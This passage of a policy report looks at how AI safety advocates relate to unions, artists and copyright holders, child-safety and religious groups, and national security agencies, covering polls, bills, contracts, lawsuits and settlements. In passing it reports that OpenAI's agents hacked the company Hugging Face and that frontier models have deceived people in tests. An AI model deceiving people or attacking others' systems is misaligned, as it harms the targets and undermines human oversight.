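| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% agreed |

A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Job loss may not feel urgent either. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people in March, found that voters worried about losing jobs to AI but did not see this as an immediate threat.

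Few people would oppose the AI Policy Institute's broad statements. In the same survey, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it.

Worry about jobs differs more by party than support for an off switch does. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about their own jobs, against 32% of employed Republicans. Support for an off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Worrying about one's job is different from favouring a policy, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, safety advocates who need Republican senators' support shouldn't assume that jobs are their best argument with Republican voters.

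There is less evidence that job-loss messages change which policies people support. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told American adults that AI was developing rapidly and might soon match human abilities. Participants expected automation somewhat sooner and became modestly more concerned about unemployment, but their policy preferences barely changed. The experiment varied what people were told about the timing of automation and didn't compare messages about job loss with messages about extinction, so it doesn't contradict the message tests. But it suggests that making people worry about their jobs won't by itself lead them to support audits of frontier models.

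Safety advocates could talk about jobs and their own concern, catastrophic risk, in the same message. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive sequence began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe. Focus groups are small, though, and can't show how people would vote.

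### Bernie Sanders's program

Senator Bernie Sanders has made the clearest political attempt to connect labor's concerns with fears of superintelligence. He began with jobs in October 2025, when his committee staff's report *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The figure came from a ChatGPT-based analysis, as Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) noted, so it is a weak forecast.

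In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new AI data centers (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared its economic gains, and that data centers did not raise electricity prices or damage communities and the environment. Because all three conditions would have to be met, neither unions nor safety advocates could end the halt by securing only the safeguards they wanted. But the halt would hurt construction unions, and a later Congress could drop any of the conditions.

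Sanders's next bill, in June, proposed public ownership. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion, so a 5% dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

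For unions, the fund offers workers an income from the machines that might replace them. Its value for safety is less certain. A commission with half the votes could press a company to delay a dangerous model, although shareholders don't normally vote on individual training runs. But the dividend would give the public a financial interest in the companies' growth, and a president who wanted faster development could nominate commissioners who agreed.

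In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office). Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

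Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans. Frontier models have already deceived people in tests, so the department might interpret that clause to cover products already on sale.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but mentions no unions. Union leaders had stood beside Sanders in April to demand a say over AI at work, but this did not commit them to a ban on superintelligence. Some safety advocates held back too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

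Sanders appeared at a September conference on AI with Steve Bannon and other Republicans. A ban on superintelligence could attract some conservatives, but they would find a 50 percent government stake in the largest AI companies much harder to accept. A Republican could support the ban without voting for public ownership because Sanders has kept the two proposals in separate bills, neither of which Congress has passed.

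## Artists, entertainment unions and copyright holders

Through their unions, Hollywood's writers and actors have won more detailed limits on their employers' use of AI than most other workers have. These writers and actors, novelists who sue over training data, and companies such as Disney want different things, though people often group them together. Screenwriters and performers fear that studios will replace them. Many authors object that AI companies copied their books without asking. Studios, publishers and record labels own large catalogues and mostly want AI companies to pay for using them. A studio that licenses its films to an AI company may profit from a product that later does its own writers' work.

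### What the strikes won

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118, over AI as well as pay. The writers' contract allows AI-generated scripts but removes much of the financial reason to use them. If a studio gives a writer an AI draft, the draft can't reduce the writer's pay or credit. The studio must disclose that AI produced the draft and can't force the writer to use AI software. The two sides didn't settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, so the guild reserved the right to challenge such training later.

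The actors' contract covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A producer needs the performer's consent and must describe the intended use. If the replica performs scenes the actor would otherwise have filmed, the producer must pay the actor for the days they would have worked. The terms are weaker for "synthetic performers", AI characters that don't copy a particular person. Producers only have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Members approved the contract by 78% to 22%, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023), and some who voted no thought the AI terms were too weak.

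SAG-AFTRA extended the consent rules to advertising in 2025. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) explains that a producer must describe the planned use of a replica at least 48 hours in advance and get written consent.

Synthetic performers became a bigger issue after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", appeared. In the 2026 film and television contract, studios said they did not intend to put synthetic performers in human roles unless this brought "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that the producer must show this value over both a human actor and a digital replica of that actor. A producer therefore can't justify a synthetic performer by citing an effect that a replica could also achieve, and actors are paid for their replicas. The contract doesn't define "significant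 additional value", so arbitrators may have to. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* says the union can seek more in damages than a human would have earned for the role, which gives studios a reason to negotiate first.

The writers' 2026 contract keeps the 2023 protections. According to the WGA's summary, a company must now also notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment. Writers can't veto the licence, and the company doesn't have to pay them.

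These contracts bind studios and producers, not the companies that build frontier models. They also last until 2030, and unions normally give up the right to strike while a contract is in force. Safety advocates who expect superintelligence before then can't count on another Hollywood strike to slow its development.

### How copyright suits could constrain AI companies

Copyright owners can ask an American court for damages, an order to stop the copying, and the destruction of illegal copies. If they registered their work in time, they can claim damages for each work without proving how much they lost, usually at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. AI companies copy so many works that even small awards for each one can add up to billions of dollars.

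The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider factors such as the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' case against Anthropic that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. But he suggested that training without permission would often be illegal if the resulting models flooded the market with competing work.

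Ross Intelligence, an AI developer, trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose. Ross's tool retrieved passages from existing decisions and didn't generate text, so a chatbot developer could argue that its case is different.

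Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* should worry developers of generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan, 2026). But not all authors want stricter copyright. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, called the Third Circuit's decision in the case a "disservice to fair use" (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Authors Alliance, 2026).

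### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. The case covered 482,460 works, so at the maximum award of $150,000 per work, Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion. But the authors might have lost, or won a sum so large that an appeals court threw it out. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion, and a new judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

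Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) shows how much of the money would reach authors. The last row of the table uses the default split, half to the author and half to the publisher.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1.5 billion |
| Lawyers' fees, expenses and administration | $122.5 million |
| Left for copyright owners | $1.378 billion |
| Works with a claim | 440,490 |
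| Payment for each work | about $3,127 |
| Author's half | about $1,564 |

The publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stood to receive about $21 million. Some authors complained that publishers were profiting from harm done to writers. About 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and sued separately. Despite several appeals, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due to go out in the week of November 23, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

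*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) shows how little the settlement changed Anthropic's models. The company must destroy its pirated copies, but it said none of its commercially released language models were trained on those collections. Some authors asked the court to order the deletion of AI models, a licensing system, or an end to training on scanned books. The judge ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Authors gave up claims over past copying and training but can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

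### Does enforcing copyright make AI safer?

Copyright might slow AI development by making data more expensive. If developers needed permission for every work, they would have to spend time and money on negotiations. A court order to delete a model would set a developer back far more than a fine. Safety advocates could also benefit if developers disclosed their training data. An auditor with a full list could check whether a model had been trained on dangerous biological research or on the answers to the tests used to assess it.

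The cost argument is weak when applied to the richest companies. According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), the company's stock market listing made the final settlement payment due within 30 days. The whole $1.5 billion settlement is less than 2% of $81.3 billion. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could also have bought the books legally, and one copy of every work on the list would have cost less than $10 million at an assumed $20 each.

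Small developers are much more vulnerable. Ross closed its service in early 2021, years before the appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. If courts required licences for all training, the largest companies could afford them, but many start-ups, universities and open-source projects could not. That would concentrate power in the companies that safety advocates most want to restrain.

Copyright also restricts the wrong material for safety advocates' purposes. The abilities that worry them most, such as hacking, depend heavily on code and on practice at tasks that a computer can check. A company could remove every novel and pop song from its training data and still build a dangerous model.

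Developers can also train in countries with looser rules. Japan has allowed most AI training on copyrighted works since 2019. In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its main claim over training because it couldn't show that the training had happened there. It then lost its remaining copyright claim in the High Court and appealed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. American companies can use foreign competition to argue for weaker copyright at home. Ross told its appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports, but the court ruled against the company.

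The case for disclosure is better, although lawsuits are an unreliable way to get it. The authors' lawyers uncovered the extent of Anthropic's downloads by demanding its internal records, but some court filings stayed sealed until January 2026 and the settlement prevented a public trial. A law could require disclosure without anyone having to sue. California has such a law, but it requires only a high-level summary of training data. A novelist might use that summary to decide whether to investigate further, but a safety auditor would learn very little from it.

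### A licence can end the dispute

An AI company can satisfy a rights holder by paying for the material, without making its models any safer. On December 11, 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and to take a $1 billion stake in the company. The deal would let users of OpenAI's Sora video generator put characters such as Mickey Mouse into their own clips. Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025) notes that it excluded performers' likenesses and voices. Fortune ran the headline *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025), but Hollywood's unions were less pleased, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026).

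A studio with a stake in an AI developer has a financial reason to oppose rules that would slow that developer. Disney's deal with OpenAI also gave OpenAI a respectable partner. In Disney's announcement, Sam Altman presented the deal as proof that AI companies and creative leaders could "work together responsibly".

The partnership lasted three months. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, and the two companies began winding down their deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney dropped the investment but said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora* reports. The deal ended because OpenAI gave up the product, so its end gives safety advocates no reason to think Disney has turned against licensing.

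Disney had also sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, together with Universal. A studio can fight one AI company while working with another, and it may see a lawsuit mainly as a way to get a better price. Safety advocates who join a studio's campaign against an AI company should expect the studio to leave once it gets a good offer.

Performers and writers are harder to satisfy with a licence because they want to keep working. Even so, the WGA's new right to discuss payment for training could give some writers a reason to favour more licensing. If studios shared licensing income, the guild would have to weigh it against the risk of its members losing work to the resulting models.

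### The British campaign

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan, with Elton John and Paul McCartney among the best-known critics. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. Beeban Kidron, a film director and campaigner for children's online safety, led an attempt in the House of Lords to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The Lords voted for disclosure several times in 2025, but the government used its majority in the Commons to keep it out of the final law.

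The campaign defeated the opt-out plan. On March 18, 2026, the government said it no longer preferred that option. But in a letter of October 13, the chair of the Commons culture committee complained that ministers still hadn't said what regulation they intended (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). A consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, hadn't started. *Protect creators' rights* (Phelan), a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, passed 10,000 signatures and got a reply promising to look at best practice.

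A coalition of British artists succeeded in blocking changes to the law, partly because existing law already requires permission for most commercial copying. The artists have had less success with disclosure requirements, which safety advocates also want and which would need a new statute. Getty's difficulties also show that existing law does little about models trained abroad.

### What safety advocates have gained

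Entertainers have given the safety movement a lot of publicity. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and SAG-AFTRA endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Their support hasn't yet secured a major law on frontier models. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 entertainers asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, which he vetoed on September 29. Twelve days earlier he had gone to the union's headquarters to sign two laws on performers' digital replicas. He could please performers on the issue closest to their work while rejecting SB 1047.

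Musicians' concerns mattered in the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn turned against the moratorium partly because it threatened a Tennessee law that protects artists' voices from AI imitation. Defeating it also preserved the states' power to regulate frontier models. Blackburn's own AI bill later attracted backers from music and film.

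## Child-safety groups and religious institutions

Senator Blackburn had another reason to turn against the moratorium, which could also have blocked state laws protecting children from AI. She is the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act and wanted Congress to pass it before overriding any state's laws. Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have since become some of the most persuasive witnesses for regulating AI, and conservative Christian groups now support their cause.

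### From lawsuits to legislation

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after talking for months with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation.

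It is hard to prove in court that a chatbot caused a death, but parents could testify to Congress before any jury had reached a verdict. Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe told their stories to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Six weeks later, the subcommittee's Republican chair, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for minors.

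Child-safety groups also want companies to check users' ages, and many want a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with children's safety in mind. A regulator could then act against a dangerous design even if it didn't break a specific rule. In 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that included this duty, but the House didn't take it up.

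On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) reports that the act would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and let states adopt stronger protections, but omits the duty of care. Blumenthal and fellow senior Democratic senator Maria Cantwell urged the House to reject it because they thought a weak bill with a good title would let Congress claim it had acted. The two chambers were still deadlocked over the text, even though nearly every legislator wants to protect children.

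### Encode's two agendas

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk assessments. Encode's first cause was closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. It later campaigned against AI-generated sexual images, which teenagers were making of their classmates. With Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode led more than 30 organisations in asking the House to pass two bills on such images. It also backed a law on AI and nuclear weapons, and then two California bills on frontier models, SB 1047 and SB 53.

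One of the two image bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law in May 2025. Its lead sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, spent the following month promoting the moratorium on state AI laws. Encode could work with Cruz on images of children while opposing him on frontier models.

The two agendas have continued to mix. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) describes a group that put preventing catastrophic risk among its top goals, along with protection from digital fakes and states' freedom to pass their own laws. The Future of Life Institute has moved from catastrophic risk towards child safety, and in July it published its own bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026).

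### The Alliance for a Better Future

The Alliance for a Better Future began as a group chat on Signal. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn recalls that a small group of conservative policy specialists used the app to organise against the moratorium in the summer of 2025. They met in September to prepare for the next attempt to pass one and adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection". They argued that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed strong federal protections for families, workers and communities.

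The alliance launched on March 23, 2026. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, had been Virginia's health secretary under a Republican governor, and its chairman, Tim Estes, runs an AI company. The policy council has representatives from nine organisations, including the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. The launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), also listed the Heritage Foundation, probably the best-known conservative think tank in Washington. But The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded, corrected its story to say Heritage was not part of the alliance.

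The alliance plans to spend at least $10 million in 2026, about a tenth of what the industry's super PAC network started with. The money pays for lobbying and for advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers. The alliance wants age limits on AI companions, more control for parents, liability for companies, and AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. In its launch poll, 77% of likely voters preferred a candidate who wanted safeguards, while 13% preferred one who opposed any restrictions because of China. The second candidate's position is more extreme than that of most Republican politicians, so the poll probably exaggerates how much voters would punish an ordinary opponent of regulation.

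The alliance connects harm to families with the control of advanced AI. Its launch video shows parents' testimony to Congress and includes the question, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" The agenda Littlejohn describes is about whether Americans will stay self-governing or "cede power to forces beyond democratic control". The warning in the same passage is about foreign adversaries and "globetrotting billionaires", whereas a safety advocate may think of a machine that nobody can switch off. But the alliance has gone beyond slogans by supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on advanced AI.

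It can also reach conservative legislators outside Washington. The Family Policy Alliance (2026), a Christian advocacy group, announced that the two organisations would supply policy proposals and advocacy tools to its family policy councils, which work in state legislatures around the country. Safety advocates have few comparable contacts in Republican states.

The slogan also implies that the alliance might accept preemption on certain terms. A federal law that gave families strong protection from chatbots might satisfy some of the alliance's members even if it overrode every state law on frontier models. Kelly told The Daily Signal that President Trump's March framework for preemption was "an excellent start" because of its direction on children's safety.

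### OpenAI and the California ballot measure

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors. Its co-sponsor Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then planned to put similar rules on the state ballot. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The company prepared a rival measure that mostly repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would win.

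On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to check ages, give parents controls, and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with children. OpenAI avoided a public fight with a children's charity, and Common Sense Media no longer had to campaign against one of the world's richest start-ups.

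Other advocates were angry. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated without the groups that had been lobbying alongside it. Matthew Myers had caused similar resentment in the 1997 tobacco talks. Bennett's group also objected that the measure covered only "severe harms", which excluded emotional distress, and that changing the measure would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In a statement from the California Senate, Senator Steve Padilla opposed writing rules for such a fast-moving technology into the state constitution.

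OpenAI decided not to go ahead with the measure. On February 12, Encode and the children's group Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision and said they would also fight any bill that copied the measure. In March, EPIC and other groups were still asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely.

The legislature then wrote its own law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The law requires companies to assess a companion chatbot's risks before release, submit to independent audits and report incidents, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Only a parent can change a child's default settings, such as time limits, and families can sue over some violations. Days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. OpenAI endorsed the bill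 on August 31, the day it passed, and Newsom signed it on September 10.

Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had said in January that he would rather lawmakers acted. The threat of a ballot measure and the groups that refused OpenAI's terms may each have helped produce the law. The outcome was better for child-safety advocates than the tobacco split, since within months they got a law that could be amended in the ordinary way.

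Adam's Law was a more limited success for safety advocates. Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). The exemption is reasonable for a law about children, but it means that a leading frontier model developer doesn't have to change anything. Google has helped states write chatbot rules while seeking exemptions for important products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

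OpenAI has made concessions on children while resisting liability elsewhere. It supported a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. But in August it also made a concession on frontier models, requesting a tougher version of a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The pressure for that request came from its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which raised concerns unrelated to children.

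Adam's Law could still help safety advocates indirectly. It will create a market for independent AI auditors and give the attorney general's staff experience reading their findings. Legislators who have voted for pre-release testing in one bill may also find it harder to call it unworkable in another.

### The cost of checking ages

To identify its young users, a chatbot company has to check or estimate every user's age. It might ask for an identity document, scan a face or guess from the way a person writes. Adults then give up some privacy, and a wrong guess can lock them out. Adam's Law relies on a less intrusive method, in which the company receives a signal showing the user's age bracket.

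Privacy advocates feared that the federal KIDS Act would push companies to verify ages across all online services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also urged Newsom to veto a social media law he signed alongside Adam's Law. It argued that the law's broad definition of "addictive" features would amount to a ban for anyone under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An AI safety group that endorses age checks to please parents could therefore lose allies who would have helped it on audits or whistleblower protections. Age checks don't reduce catastrophic risk, so the group would have little reason of its own to take a side.

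### What religious leaders have endorsed

The Family Policy Alliance is a Christian organisation, but it doesn't speak for a church. Religious bodies and leaders have also made statements about AI, and these carry very different kinds of authority.

| Statement | Who adopted it | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | Formal teaching for about 1.4 billion Catholics, though it doesn't tell legislators how to vote |
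| Evangelical statement of principles on AI, 2019 | The Southern Baptists' policy arm and dozens of other evangelicals | The signers |
| Southern Baptist resolution on AI, 2023 | Delegates to the denomination's annual meeting | Nobody formally, since each congregation governs itself |
| Letter to President Trump, May 2025 | The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez | The two signers |
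| Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2020 | A Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM and others; Jewish and Muslim representatives from 2023 | The signers, voluntarily |

Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending workers, and the new pope thought AI raised similar questions about dignity, justice and labor. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

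In an address to AI scientists on October 30, 2026, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also asked that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force remain under human oversight. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. Safety advocates who want a treaty on AI could quote that last point almost verbatim.

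The 2019 evangelical statement accepted that AI would far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it could ever have a person's worth or take over a person's moral responsibility. The Southern Baptist resolution urged Christians to help shape the technology early and called for human dignity to be central to any regulation. Moore and Rodriguez came much closer to the safety movement's position. They asked Trump to support AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but to oppose autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

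The Rome Call commits its signers to six principles, including transparency, inclusion and reliability. The Abu Dhabi Peace Forum, a Muslim organisation, and a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate joined in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions followed at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024. It is the broadest of these statements, but its principles are general enough that Microsoft and IBM signed at the start, and it includes no call to stop building more powerful systems.

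### Where belief and AI safety diverge

Many religious believers and safety advocates agree that people should stay in charge of AI, but for different reasons. A Catholic bishop may object to a machine deciding who gets medical treatment, even if it decides well, because he believes a person ought to answer for the choice. A safety advocate might accept the same machine if it were reliable and people could correct it.

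Catholic teaching is also cautious about the word "intelligence". *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, treats AI as a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it. It also says that the possible threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention. The theology is compatible with the safety argument, because a system wouldn't need a soul or real understanding to break into a power station. But a reader could take the document's view of intelligence to mean that superintelligence is a fantasy and that banning it is a waste of effort.

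Rights for AI systems are harder to agree on. Some safety advocates think future systems might be able to suffer and want research into what humans would owe them. Leo and the evangelical signers reject equal status for machines on principle. The two sides can still oppose legal personhood together, since a company could use it to shift blame for an accident onto its own product. A safety group that also campaigned for AI welfare would probably lose many of its religious allies.

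Churches and AI safety advocates also have different priorities. A church that must choose may well put pornography, jobs or AI companions ahead of tests for loss of control. Safety advocates face the same problem with unions, but a company might satisfy a union with a job guarantee, which wouldn't settle a pastor's moral objection to AI companions.

### Do clergy change minds or votes?

There is no direct evidence yet that clergy have changed their congregants' views on AI, or that a religious statement has changed a legislator's vote. Littlejohn credits his Signal group with a "non-trivial role" in defeating the moratorium, but he was a participant, and many other groups were lobbying the same senators.

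Research on Pope Francis's 2015 climate encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, suggests some caution. Nan Li, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues found that Americans who had heard of it were more divided along political lines than those who had not. Conservative Catholics tended to discount the pope's credibility on climate change instead of changing their minds. AI was less partisan than climate change when *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared, so Leo may have a more receptive audience, but that advantage could disappear if one party adopts AI safety as its own cause.

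Evangelical leaders had more success with their members on immigration. The political scientist Michele Margolis found in an experiment that a message from a coalition of these leaders made born-again Christians more supportive of immigration reform. The Senate passed a reform bill in 2013 with the coalition's support, but the House never voted on it.

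## The national security community

Security officials can help make AI safety respectable among Republican senators, as evangelical leaders may among conservative voters. They can also test a model against secret intelligence, block the sale of a chip or shut a company out of defence contracts, often without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, which no safety petition or protest had achieved.

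### Shared fears and government secrets

Security officials and safety advocates fear many of the same events. A model that finds unknown flaws in software could help a hostile government shut down a power grid, and one that is capable enough in biology might help a small group make a pathogen. Both also worry about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back.

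Safety advocates and national security officials have different fears when the developer is American. Advocates who expect people to lose control of advanced AI expect it from any careless developer, including one that works for the Pentagon. Officials worry more about who owns the strongest system. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump told security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording could have come from a safety researcher, but the memorandum's main purpose was to speed up the use of AI in national security.

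National security agencies have knowledge and legal powers that unions and churches lack. For example, a company can't lawfully collect nuclear weapons secrets to test whether its chatbot reveals them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, already has those secrets and has tested Anthropic's models for such leaks. The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports, and the National Security Agency (NSA) knows how foreign hackers work. Republicans who would ignore a safety organisation also take these agencies' warnings seriously.

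### How a problem becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1997), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how a problem moves from ordinary politics into national security, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority, such as a president or a general, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, usually the state. The speaker then asks for measures that the normal rules wouldn't allow, such as secrecy or a ban without a hearing. Securitization succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts this, and the speaker can then break the normal rules. The audience may be the voters, a legislature or a few senior officials.

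Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set aside whether the danger is real, since leaders can securitize a trivial danger and ignore a grave one. Later scholars, often known as the Paris School, added that securitization can happen through routine, as when an agency gains a budget, a database and a testing programme without anyone declaring an emergency.

In a 2023 declaration, safety advocates compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They wanted to protect humanity, and for that purpose a reckless American lab is as bad as a reckless Chinese one. Officials have adopted much of the warning, but they want to protect the United States, so they see an American lead in AI as part of the defence.

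The table applies the theory to four American measures of 2026.

| Measure | Who declared the threat | Who had to accept it | Power sought or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bills on chip exports | Senators of both parties | Congress and the president | A ban on selling the best chips to China; tracking of chips abroad |
| Executive order of June 2 | President Trump | AI companies, which could decline | Secret tests of models before release |
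| Letter of June 12 to Anthropic | The commerce secretary | Other officials; Anthropic had to obey | An unpublished licence requirement for two models |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | The defense secretary | Pentagon staff and contractors, and later judges | Exclusion from Pentagon systems |

Only the chip bills needed the consent of elected legislators.

### From "safety" to "security"

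In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, but would not work on freedom of speech. That June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre's work on cyber and biological risks and also told it to assess foreign AI systems.

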